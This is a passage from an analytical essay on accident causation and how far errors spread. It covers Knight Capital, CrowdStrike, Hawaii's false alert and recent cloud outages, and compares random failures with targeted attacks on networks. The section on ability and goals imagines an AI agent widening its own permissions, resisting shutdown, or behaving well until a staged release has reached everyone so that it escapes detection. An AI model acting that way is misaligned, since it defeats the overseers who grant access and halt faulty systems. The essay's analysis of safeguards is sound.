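The lists are incomplete. They leave out Hawaii's ambiguous prompt because a clearer one would not have stopped an officer who believed the attack was real. Some entries are only probable. For example, the SEC wrote that retesting Power Peg in 2005 "could have" revealed the missing counter. That wording is right because a tester can overlook a fault.

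In most rows, the trigger is the item least likely to have worried anyone beforehand. Knight's router handled customer orders all day, and CrowdStrike released content files several times a day. Hawaii's officers regularly sent test messages from the menu that also held the live alert. Choosing the live alert was unusual, but it was the officer's job if he thought a missile was coming. The 2010 sale fits this pattern least well. The same firm had sold as much within the previous year without a crash, but much more slowly.

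Under the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, but the test doesn't rank causes. The New York Stock Exchange's decision to open a new trading program also counts as a cause of Knight's loss, though nobody would blame the loss on it. Researchers who study accidents disagree about which of the many conditions deserve attention.

### Faults that exist before the accident

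The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors with an immediate effect, usually made by front-line staff such as pilots or control-room operators. Latent failures are earlier decisions, often by designers or managers, whose harm stays hidden until something else brings it out. He compared them to germs in the body that cause illness only when combined with stress or some other outside factor. On his account, operators often add only the last condition needed for an accident.

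Reason's figures came from a nuclear industry institute's analysis of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984, which counted 387 root causes. People had introduced at least 92% of these causes, but Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8%. That estimate is less certain than it looks because it matches one narrow category, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the 52% of causes that the institute classed as human performance problems. An operator's misunderstanding of an instruction may have been counted in a different category.

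Reason advised looking for latent failures instead of trying to prevent every trigger, because nobody can foresee all the triggers. He admitted that this would fail if people could find latent failures only after an accident. Three of the four cases support his advice. An engineer at CrowdStrike could have counted 21 fields and 20 inputs without knowing what rule the company would release in July. Knight could have retested Power Peg in any of seven years, and Hawaii's planners had already noticed that they had no "all clear" message. This is easier to say now that the faults are known.

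Richard Cook, a physician, was less hopeful about finding faults in advance. His *How Complex Systems Fail* set out 18 short propositions about hospitals, transport, power generation and similar systems. He argued that such systems always contain flaws, and that each looks minor because a catastrophe needs several at once. He therefore called it "fundamentally wrong" to name a root cause afterwards, and thought the habit came from a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applied this to software failures, and added that engineers who are uncomfortable discussing mistakes want an investigation to end quickly, which encourages a simple answer.

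Official inquiries have often listed several causes even when their wording suggested one. CrowdStrike called its report a root cause analysis but blamed a "confluence" of shortcomings, according to The Hacker News (2024). The FCC called the officer's misunderstanding in Hawaii a "primary human error", but its final report, quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, also cited poor supervision and the lack of a second sign-off.

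The claim that every accident has several causes is not very informative, because the but-for test always produces several. Cook also made a testable claim, that an identical accident is extremely unlikely even before anything is fixed, because the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing. But this fits software badly. Code does not wear out, and the faults at Knight and CrowdStrike stayed unchanged until something activated them. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn its file and fixed nothing else, the next rule with a specific value in the 21st field would have crashed computers again.

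Cook's warning about narrow repairs holds up better. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks used test data in a weekend exercise and mistakenly kept using it on Monday morning to generate price quotes, which caused a costly trading error. In response, the firm limited the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any other system, and ten months later another system sent millions of them.

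### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson objected to explaining accidents as chains of events. An investigator can always add an earlier event, so the start of the chain depends on where the investigator stops. Someone who wants to assign blame often stops at a person who seems to deserve it.

People can also agree on the events but disagree about why one led to the next. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly toward a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R", the letter printed on his chart, but that letter selected a different beacon in the flight computer, and the aircraft turned toward mountains and crashed. Leveson gave seven explanations of the mistake, including that the captain had skipped the usual check by the other pilot and that the chart and the computer used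 different codes, and each is enough to explain the wrong turn.

Her example of a chemical reactor in England is more like the flash crash. The programmers had set the control computer to sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if a fault appeared. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor. The computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so it held the flow at a low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

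Leveson therefore treated safety as a problem of control. A system needs constraints on what its parts may do together, and accidents happen when these are not adequately enforced. At Knight, one such constraint was that the shares traded should never exceed the customer's order. The counter enforced this limit until 2005, but nothing enforced it afterward. Reliable parts cannot replace this enforcement. Hawaii's network, for example, delivered a false warning as efficiently as it would have delivered a true one.

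Leveson's advice differs most from Reason's in the case of the flash crash. An inspector looking for defects might have approved the selling program, the high-frequency traders' software and the exchange's computers one by one. Leveson's advice would have led the inspector to look for constraints that kept total selling within the amount buyers could absorb, and very few of those acted before prices had fallen a long way. Reason could reply that running the program without a minimum price was itself a latent failure, since he included bad decisions as well as broken parts. But the same setting might have been harmless in a market with more buyers, so the danger came from the combination of the program and the market, which nobody was responsible for checking.

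### Whether a well-run organisation can avoid them

Charles Perrow expected accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems however well people ran them. A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the group's work in the mid-1980s and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied organisations that did dangerous work under time pressure with almost no catastrophic failures, including US air traffic control, a California power company and two aircraft carriers. They called these *high-reliability organisations*.

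La Porte's group found organisations that switched between following fixed steps and improvising, though Perrow had doubted that one organisation could train people to do both. On ordinary days, staff followed rank and standard procedures. When work became intense, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill, and colleagues gathered behind an overloaded air traffic controller and silently pointed out dangers on the screen. In an emergency, everyone took up a role they had rehearsed. Weick and his colleagues later emphasised habits of mind, such as constant attention to possible failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* adds that such organisations generalise from each failure and look for wider reforms, which is the opposite of what Knight did in 2011.

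Critics doubt that the group studied the right systems. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) pointed out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept it loosely coupled. Controllers leave space between aircraft, so they have time to correct a mistake. If so, air traffic control's safety record supports Perrow's warning about tight coupling.

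The way the school identified its examples is also a problem. Roberts had proposed that an organisation should qualify if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that almost any organisation still in business would pass this test. If every order counted as a chance to fail, Knight's router might have passed on July 31, 2012, the day before it failed.

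Perrow's theory also fits the accident record poorly. Leveson and colleagues noted that he had classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners crashed very rarely. Mining, which he rated as much less complex and tightly coupled, had a long history of accidents. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they failed. Leveson and colleagues concluded that accidents are not inevitable in any industry, because engineers can choose designs with more slack, though these are usually less efficient.

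Knight is the best case for the high-reliability school. Its staff saw the trouble when the market opened and only had to disconnect one system. An organisation with a rehearsed emergency role would probably have lost far less. CrowdStrike supports Perrow more, because the computers crashed soon after receiving the file, and even an excellent response could only have protected those that had not yet downloaded it. The school's advice applies less to the flash crash, which arose between firms with no common management. Hawaii shows that frequent practice isn't enough if nobody rehearses correcting a mistake.

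### What the trigger decides

The systems view can go too far in dismissing the trigger, which determines when the damage happens. Power Peg harmed nobody for seven years because nothing activated it.

Timing can also decide whether an accident happens at all. Leveson argued that if a worker had not left out a disk while washing pipes at Bhopal, India, in 1984, something else would have triggered the gas leak, because the plant's owners had already cut staff, maintenance and refrigeration. She quoted the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought that in general another trigger was very likely. But the prediction holds only if the fault is still there when the next trigger comes. Knight had meant to delete Power Peg that week, and if the first flagged orders had come a month later, someone might have noticed the eighth server. Not every trigger was enough at Bhopal either, since a similar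 leak the year before had not caused a catastrophe.

Leveson's point about where to stop tracing causes also applies when blame moves from operators to managers. Reason traced latent failures mainly to senior decision-makers, but they too worked under pressure from customers, owners and competitors. An investigator who excuses the operator for acting sensibly in the circumstances needs a reason not to excuse the manager as well.

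A narrower version of the single-action claim survives these objections: one action can be enough to cause a disaster in a system that already contains latent faults. The flash crash requires a slightly broader wording, because its background conditions included thin trading and risky settings as well as faults. In symbols, with T for possible triggers and L for the conditions already present:

harm occurs if (T1 or T2 or … or Tn) and L1 and L2 and L3

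T1 is sufficient if and only if all the L conditions hold. The single-action view is compatible with Cook's because it takes the background conditions as given, whereas Cook treats them as part of what needs explaining.

When any of several triggers could start an accident, removing a background condition they all need is more effective than removing one trigger. At Knight Capital, 212 customer orders each started a separate loop. Without the first order, the second would have started the accident, and removing any one order would have prevented only about half a percent of the trades on average.

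Suppose each of ten officers has an independent 5% chance of sending a false alert in a given year. The chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dismissing one officer lowers it only to 37%. But if one careless officer has a 40% chance and the other nine have 1% each, dismissing the careless one cuts the total from 45% to 9%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument for dismissal depends on how much riskier the person is than others in the same job. In Hawaii, the officer may have been a greater risk than the others, given his reported history of confusing drills with real events. Even so, removing "this is not a drill" from the recording would have reduced the risk from every officer who heard it. At Knight and CrowdStrike, dismissing the people whose input triggered the failure would have made even less sense. Knight's customers had sent valid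 orders, and CrowdStrike's engineers had filled in a field that the company's specification allowed them to use.

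## What sets the size of the damage

How likely an accident is and how much damage it does are separate questions. The officer in Hawaii may have been more likely than his colleagues to send a false alert, but any of them would have reached the same phones by choosing the same menu item. Accidental keystrokes that selected that item would have reached them too. This suggests that how far the effects of an action spread depends on the access point, not on the actor's intelligence or goals. The SEC made a narrower version of this claim about brokers when it wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

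### Two ways to multiply an error

Some accidents repeat the same action many times. Their total harm is

H = r × t × a

H is the total harm, r is the rate (the number of actions per second or minute), t is the time to halt, and a is the average harm per action. Other accidents are broadcasts, in which one action reaches many receivers at once:

H = n × b

Here n is the number of receivers reached, such as phones or computers, and b is the average harm per receiver.

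Knight's router made about 1,480 executions a second for 45 minutes, and the firm lost an average of about $115 on each, or $460 million in total. The loss per execution depended on how far Knight's own orders had moved prices, so the average allows only rough comparisons. At that average, a trader who made the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in the same time and lost about $31,000. If Knight had stopped the router after one minute, it would have lost about $10 million.

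The selling program of 2010 also repeated one action, but its harm per contract varied widely, since prices rose while it was selling fastest. The contracts it sold when few buyers were left probably did most of the damage. The rate mattered partly because fast selling left fewer buyers, which increased the harm per contract.

The Hawaii and CrowdStrike errors were both broadcasts. In Hawaii, the alert system's reach fixed the number of receivers before the alert was sent, but the harm to each grew as the correction was delayed. In the CrowdStrike case, the number of receivers also grew with the delay, by an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. At that rate, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have limited the number to about 1.1 million, though downloads may well have been faster at the start.

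It makes sense to say that one factor dominated only in comparison with some other event, so the table names one for each case.

| Case | Formula | Factor that dominated | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Repeated actions | Rate | A trader making the same error by hand |
| Flash crash | Repeated actions | Harm per contract | The same sale in a market with more buyers |
| Hawaii | Broadcast | Receivers reached | An officer who alarms only his colleagues |
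| CrowdStrike | Broadcast | Receivers reached | The same file on one test computer |

Neither formula has a term for the actor's intelligence or goals. That does not prove the claim, because intelligence and goals could still change the factors the formulas include.

### Knight's smaller error

In October 2011, one of Knight's desks left test data in use, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The router error at the same firm ten months later cost about 61 times as much.

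The 2011 system produced quotes, which are offers that do nothing until another trader accepts them. The router sent out orders to be filled, so it did not have to wait for anyone to notice a mistaken price. The quotes also came from a single market-making desk, while the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

How long each error ran before it was stopped may have mattered as much, but the SEC's order does not give the duration of the 2011 error or the number of trades it produced. At the router's average rate of loss, Knight would have lost $7.5 million in about 44 seconds, but the desk could equally have lost it over several hours. The comparison therefore shows that harm at one firm could vary about sixtyfold when neither program had a goal, but not how much of the difference came from speed and how much from duration.

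The smaller loss did not make Knight examine that desk closely. The firm's written description of its risk controls omitted the desk until July 2012, although the desk had produced more erroneous trades in the preceding months.

### The arithmetic of a staged release

A staged release reduces the number of receivers in a broadcast. Let N be the total number of machines, f the share of them in the first group, and d the chance that the company catches a fault there. With chance d, only f × N machines receive the fault. With chance 1 − d, all N do. The expected number of machines hit, E, is

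E = N × (d × f + 1 − d)

For CrowdStrike's 8.5 million machines, with a first group of 1% and a 90% chance of catching the fault, this gives

8,500,000 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) = 926,500

The fault would hit 85,000 machines nine times in ten and all 8.5 million once in ten. Averaged over many imagined releases, that is about 930,000 machines, or 11% of the number that crashed, though no single release would produce that figure.

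| First group | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of machines | 4,675,000 | 1,615,000 | 926,500 |
| 1% | 4,292,500 | 926,500 | 169,150 |
| 0.1% | 4,254,250 | 857,650 | 93,415 |

Compared with the middle of the table, a first group one tenth as large lowers the expected number of machines hit by about 69,000. Cutting the chance of missing the fault from 10% to 1% lowers it by about 757,000. At 90% detection, even a first group of one machine would leave an expected 850,000 machines hit.

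Detection matters more here because the chance of a miss is larger than the first group's share of the total. If m is the chance of a miss, or 1 − d, the formula becomes E = N × (m + f − m × f). Swapping m and f leaves E unchanged, so whichever is larger contributes more. A company that sends its updates to 10% of customers first and misses 1% of faults would gain more from shrinking the first group than from improving detection.

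More stages help if each can catch faults that the earlier ones missed. If CrowdStrike had followed the 1% group with a release to 10% of machines, and this stage had caught 90% of the faults the first missed, the expected number of affected machines would have fallen to 238,000. But stages often miss the same faults. Repeating CrowdStrike's wildcard tests on more machines, for example, would not have revealed the missing input.

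The release system can also fail. In 2020, Microsoft meant to send an update to its log-in service to five groups, one after another, but a defect in the release software sent it to all five at once, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. This made f equal to 1. The same defect damaged the data Microsoft needed for an automatic rollback, so its engineers had to reverse the update by hand.

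### Later outages

Three large cloud outages in 2025 and one in 2026 are a useful test because the companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

| Outage | What went wrong | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy entry with blank fields | Every region | Recovery began after about 40 minutes, and took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), October 2025 | An empty address record | Mainly one region | Just under 3 hours for the database, 14½ hours in all |
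| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized data file | The whole network | About 3 hours for the main failure |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Overloaded servers | More than 80% of the servers in one gateway | Almost 24 hours |

#### Slow releases and fast data

Google released its new code in stages and still had a worldwide failure. Its incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On May 29 Google added a feature to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code crashed if it met a blank field, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy entry was present, and none was present during the release. The staged release therefore had almost no chance of revealing the fault, however small the first stage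 was.

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud's policy database received an entry with blank fields and copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control, the system that checks API requests against those policies, then crashed in every region. Google released Service Control's software region by region but sent policy data to all regions at once. CrowdStrike had treated software and data in much the same way a year earlier.

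At Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, a gradual change made a fault harder to recognise. Engineers were changing the permissions on a group of databases a few at a time (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query to these databases generated a new copy of a file that helps a machine-learning model tell automated visitors from people, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network. On the changed databases, the query returned duplicate rows, which went into the file. The network therefore failed when the query ran on a changed database and recovered when it ran on an unchanged one. Staff at first suspected an attack, and the company's status page, which ran outside its own network, happened to go down as well.

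Cloudflare's software had a limit of 200 entries for this file, well above the 60 or so it normally used. The limit did not protect the system because the software crashed when the faulty file exceeded it, instead of rejecting the file and keeping the previous one.

#### Boundaries that held, and one that failed

The AWS outage started without any human action that day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), automated programs maintained the address records for DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in the Northern Virginia region. One copy of the program was unusually slow in applying an old plan for these records. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with the old one, which the second copy deleted, leaving the record empty. Computers could no longer find the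 database, and the automation could not repair the record.

Most of the damage stayed in one region because AWS runs its regions largely separately. Customers who kept copies of their data elsewhere could still use those copies. But some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift checked their log-ins in Northern Virginia. An engineer would have had to know about that dependency beforehand to estimate the number of receivers.

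Microsoft's boundaries were less effective. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports the company's explanation, given by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna. A software fix for the gateway, the servers that pass traffic to many Microsoft 365 services, contained a latent fault. Microsoft had released the fix in stages over several weeks from July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The fault appeared under heavy load and was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had mostly tested older types with fewer cores.

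On November 12, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic onto the gateway about 15 hours earlier. At the busiest time of the US day, some servers stopped responding, and the traffic system sent their work to the others. If the load spreads evenly, losing 14% of servers increases the work of each remaining server by about 16%, and losing half doubles it. Each failure therefore made the next more likely. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the cascade, but a separate problem disabled them, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

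Neither formula describes this growth well, because both treat the number of receivers as fixed. In a cascade, that number depends on how many parts have already failed. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that Microsoft plans smaller failure zones, which would lower the maximum number of receivers.

#### How long the failures lasted

How long each outage lasted depended largely on how well the company had prepared to stop the failure. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and they had already built a switch to turn off the new code. Cloudflare spent about two hours investigating other explanations before it was confident that the file was the cause. Cloudflare reported that configuration changes caused another outage on December 5, which lasted about 25 minutes.

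Microsoft's usual methods for reversing a change did not work quickly on this one, which was months old. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the final incident report, dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). The full cost was probably higher, since many customers would not have been insured against such losses.

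A failure in US air traffic control on November 13, 2026 may be another example. A contractor was installing a router at a remote radio site in Arkansas, work it had done thousands of times, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, and the trouble reached 17 of the country's 22 en-route control centres. Investigators had not established the cause by mid-November, so the link between the router work and the flood of traffic is provisional. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reported that some radio and radar links kept working and that nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The harm per receiver was thus far below what a loss of all contact might have caused.

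These events support part of the claim, that great harm does not require an intelligent actor. A permissions change, a blank field and two programs running in an unlucky order each disrupted services on a very large scale. But none of the events involved an intelligent adversary, so they can't show whether one would have done more damage. The sample also includes only disasters. A powerful access point limits how much harm an action can do, and most actions taken there do far less than that. Cloudflare sent out a file every five minutes, or 288 a day, almost always harmlessly.

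### What ability and goals can change

The claim assumes a fixed access point, but a capable actor can gain access that nobody gave it. It might steal an administrator's password, persuade a colleague to approve a request, or find a flaw in the software that enforces permissions. The formulas still apply to whatever it does next, but the number of receivers now depends partly on its ability. An AI agent that could widen its own permissions would be such an actor.

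One reply is that the faulty components in these cascades did not need the ability to break into other systems, because their owners had already connected them to everything they damaged. Removing needless connections would have helped against these errors and would also hinder an intruder. It protects less well against an intruder, though, because a barrier that can stop an accident may not withstand repeated attempts to get through it.

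Goals mainly affect how long it takes to halt a system. Knight's router would have stopped trading once someone disconnected it, and it had no goal that would have made it try to reconnect. A person determined to keep trading could have falsified the position reports or restarted the program elsewhere.

But systems without goals can also be hard to stop. At Microsoft, servers that came back into service failed again under the backlog of traffic. At AWS, the system that manages physical servers could not recover even after the database did. It had so many connections to renew that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers broke the cycle by slowing the incoming work and restarting machines. This worked because the backlog, unlike an opponent, could not adapt to each fix and force them to find another.

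Skill also helps an actor choose the worst moment. Microsoft's outage needed extra traffic from Teams, missing capacity and a busy time of day. If each of these were present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all three would coincide 0.1% of the time, or less than nine hours a year. A single action at a random moment would have only a 0.1% chance of falling in those hours, while an actor who could observe the conditions could wait for them. Such an actor could also behave well until a staged release had reached everyone, which would lower the chance of detection. Microsoft's faulty fix went undetected in this way by accident, so the worst case doesn't require skill, but skill can make it much more frequent. The choice of target raises a similar problem, which research on attacks against networks has measured.

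If an actor already has the access it needs, a given command at a given moment does the same immediate damage whoever gives it and for whatever reason. Ability and goals matter before the command, when the actor seeks access and chooses when to act, and afterwards, if it keeps going or resists attempts to stop it. An automatic stop at Knight's $2 million limit would probably have stopped the router, but a trader who wanted to exceed that limit might have looked for an account without one.

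## Random errors compared with optimized actions

An error seems much less dangerous than an attack because nobody aims it at a target. How much less dangerous depends on how many errors there are and where they tend to occur.

Researchers often describe infrastructure as a *network* of *nodes*, such as power stations or computers, joined by links. A node with far more links than most is a *hub*. Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes, one of them a hub, and collapses only if the hub fails. An attacker who knows which node is the hub brings down the network on the first try. A random failure, equally likely to strike any node, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the hub. If engineers repair each node before the next one fails, the chance that *n* independent failures include the hub is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

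| Random failures | Chance that at least one hits the hub |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 2,302 | 90% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

A network with a few thousand small failures a year would therefore probably lose its hub within the year, so many undirected errors can do the same damage as a targeted attack. Much of the attacker's advantage also comes from knowing which node is the hub. An attacker without that knowledge would have to try the nodes one by one, and would need about 500 tries on average.

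Large numbers of random errors are a much poorer substitute for deliberate targeting when collapse requires a combination of failures. If two particular nodes have to fail together, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and it takes about 346,000 random pairs to give an even chance of hitting the right one. For three particular nodes, the figure is about 115 million. A single accident can still cause a collapse when most of the combination is already in place. CrowdStrike's sensor had a missing input and a missing bounds check for months, so one ordinary file was enough to complete the combination.

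### Losing a random node and losing a hub

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) made the best-known measurement of this difference in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They built two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had its links spread fairly evenly. In the other, called a *scale-free* network, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and many nodes with only one or two links. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest route between two nodes.

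Removing a random 5% of the nodes from the scale-free network left the average route length unchanged, while removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In the evenly linked network, how the team chose the nodes made no substantial difference. The team also recorded when each network broke into small pieces and repeated the tests on a map of the Internet and a sample of web pages.

| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Most connected nodes first |
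|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly linked model | 10,000 | Breaks up at about 28% | Similar |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | Shrinks gradually, with no sharp break | Breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet map | 6,209 | Holds together at high rates | Breaks up at about 3% |
| Web sample | 325,729 | Holds together at high rates | Breaks up at about 6.7% |

Choosing targets does more damage than random errors only where some targets matter much more than others. Even then, 3% of the Internet map is about 186 nodes, far more than a single action would normally remove. But the test leaves out cascades, because removing a node in it doesn't affect whether the others keep working.

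*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models how one node's failure can overload others. A node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is its starting load plus a fixed percentage. With a 20% margin, a node that starts with 100 routes can carry 120. When a node fails, its routes shift to other nodes. Any node pushed above its capacity also fails, and the routes shift again.

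In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, an attack that removed one heavily loaded node disabled more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little. Even when every node's capacity was doubled, the network still shrank by more than 20% after an attack. Networks in which every node had three links had no cascades, even with only 5% spare capacity.

Motter and Lai also tested a map of the western US power grid with 4,941 nodes. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with doubled capacity. Removing the node with the most links did not have this effect, so an attacker would have needed to know the loads as well as the map.

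These results are weaker evidence about random failure than they seem. On the power grid, Motter and Lai averaged the random failures over 50 starting nodes and the attacks over five. If those five had been the only dangerous nodes in the grid, 50 random choices would have had about a 5% chance of including any of them. The average is low because random failures rarely hit a dangerous node, but one that does causes the same cascade as an attack on that node.

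### Shocks that look like any other

An attacker can target a weak point only if something distinguishes it from the rest of the network. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) presents a model in which sometimes nothing does. Each node starts "off" and switches "on" once a certain fraction of its neighbours are on. With a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours switches on as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but a node with six neighbours does not, because one in six is about 17%.

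Watts switched on one random node in a network of 1,000 nodes with about six links each, and repeated this 1,000 times. Almost every cascade was tiny, but one spread through essentially the whole network. The shock that started it had looked like any other. In networks this dense, ordinary nodes are much more likely than the best-connected ones to be the trigger, because there are so many of them. Targeting hubs would work much better in sparser networks, where most nodes have few links.

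One large cascade in 1,000 trials is not enough to estimate how often large cascades happen. The model is mainly about people who copy each other's choices, and Watts acknowledged that data on the sizes of real cascades were too scarce to test it. Still, the model resembles the view of Aldrich and his co-authors that any of millions of actions might have set off the 2010 flash crash.

### How far the models fit real infrastructure

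In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) strongly criticized the claim that the Internet depends on a few hubs. They examined individual routers, the machines that pass data from one link to the next. A router can handle only so much data, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators have reason to combine traffic onto a few fast ones. The core of Abilene, a US academic network, was a sparse mesh of routers in 11 cities. The routers with many links were at the network's edge, where a failure would affect only local users.

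Doyle and colleagues also compared toy networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but in different arrangements. The one built around central hubs could carry less than 1% as much traffic as the one modelled on Abilene. Link counts therefore cannot show whether a network has a critical hub. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology by Constructing Null Models*, a later study of three Internet maps, likewise found that link counts alone do not determine how well a network withstands cascades.

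This criticism is convincing for routers but only partly answers Albert and colleagues, whose Internet map treated each *autonomous system*, a network controlled by one organisation, as a single node. Broken equipment rarely takes down an organisation's whole network, but sending the same bad file to every machine can, as happened at Cloudflare in November 2025. Cloudflare's equipment was spread around the world, so a map of cables would have shown no single weak point, but the access point that sent out the file was a hub.

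In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested the network approach to power grids against a model that approximates how current flows. Simple network models often shift a failed node's load to its neighbours, but real current follows physical laws and may take a more distant path. They simulated the loss of ten nodes in each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid.

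| How the ten nodes were selected | Average size of blackout |
|---|---|
| Those carrying the most power | 72% |
| At random | 20% |
| Those carrying the least power | 5% |

Targeted failures caused blackouts 3.6 times as large, on average, as random ones, but ten random failures still did considerable damage. The areas had between 336 and 1,473 nodes, so ten nodes were at most 3% of an area's nodes. Motter and Lai found much less damage from random failures, but they removed only one node at a time, so the results are not directly comparable.

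The simpler network measures were roughly right about averages but poor at predicting single cases. Hines and colleagues found that many failures that cut off less than 10% of the routes to generators still caused very large blackouts. The worst attack also differed from one measure to another, so an attacker who had only a map could choose badly. The model Hines and colleagues used is also simplified, since it replaces operators' decisions with fixed rules.

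### Protected against the expected fault

A system may be weakest where its designers expected the least trouble. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty, and a spark burns the whole connected block of trees it lands in. To save as many trees as possible, a planner puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken blocks of trees where they are rare.

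This works very well for the expected sparks. On average, more than 90% of the squares still held a living tree after a spark. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because the biggest blocks are in the areas the planner thought safe. A random spark there can burn the same block an arsonist would have chosen. The planner could guard against this with more firebreaks, but would lose some trees. Carlson and Doyle's *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes such systems as "robust yet fragile".

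Carlson and Doyle stressed that their forest model does not represent any specific system, so its numbers can't be applied to a power grid or a cloud service. The pattern is still recognisable in the outages of 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike and Google had both released new software in stages to contain errors, but had no similar protection for data.

A safeguard can also cause a failure. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argued in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that highly developed systems are complex mainly because complexity makes them robust, but that it can also make them fragile in new ways. At AWS, a second copy of a program helps if the first one fails, but the October 2025 outage happened because two copies interfered with each other.

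### Flaws that chance rarely finds

Computer security offers the strongest evidence that a few deliberately chosen faults can do more harm than many random ones. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is about cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages that let computers prove their identity or agree on a secret key. Schneier (2001) explains in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that an engineer who programs "Murphy's computer" has to expect random faults and mistakes. On "Satan's computer", an opponent controls the network and can give a wrong answer at the worst possible moment.

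One of their examples is a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He repeated this with a new number each time and taught the method to other people. Random damage to a strip might, very rarely, have produced another customer's valid number, but it would not have kept producing new ones.

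Other attacks need several correct steps in order. Ordinary errors almost never produce such a sequence, for the same reason that random failures rarely hit three particular nodes at once. Anderson and Needham compared one of these attacks to playing two chess grandmasters by post and passing each one's moves to the other. An intruder who relays messages this way can impersonate one computer to another. The protocol, which Needham had helped design, had three messages, yet nobody noticed the flaw for 17 years. A flaw in another short protocol went unnoticed for 12 years.

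Many deliberate attacks are simpler than that. Surveys of banking systems and electricity meters, cited by Anderson and Needham, found that most actual security failures came from people exploiting ordinary design and management blunders. An error could have exposed many of those blunders too. Also, not everyone with a harmful aim searches for the weakest point. Navinder Sarao, for example, placed his fake orders to make trading profits, not to bring down the market.

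### Why errors often land on hubs

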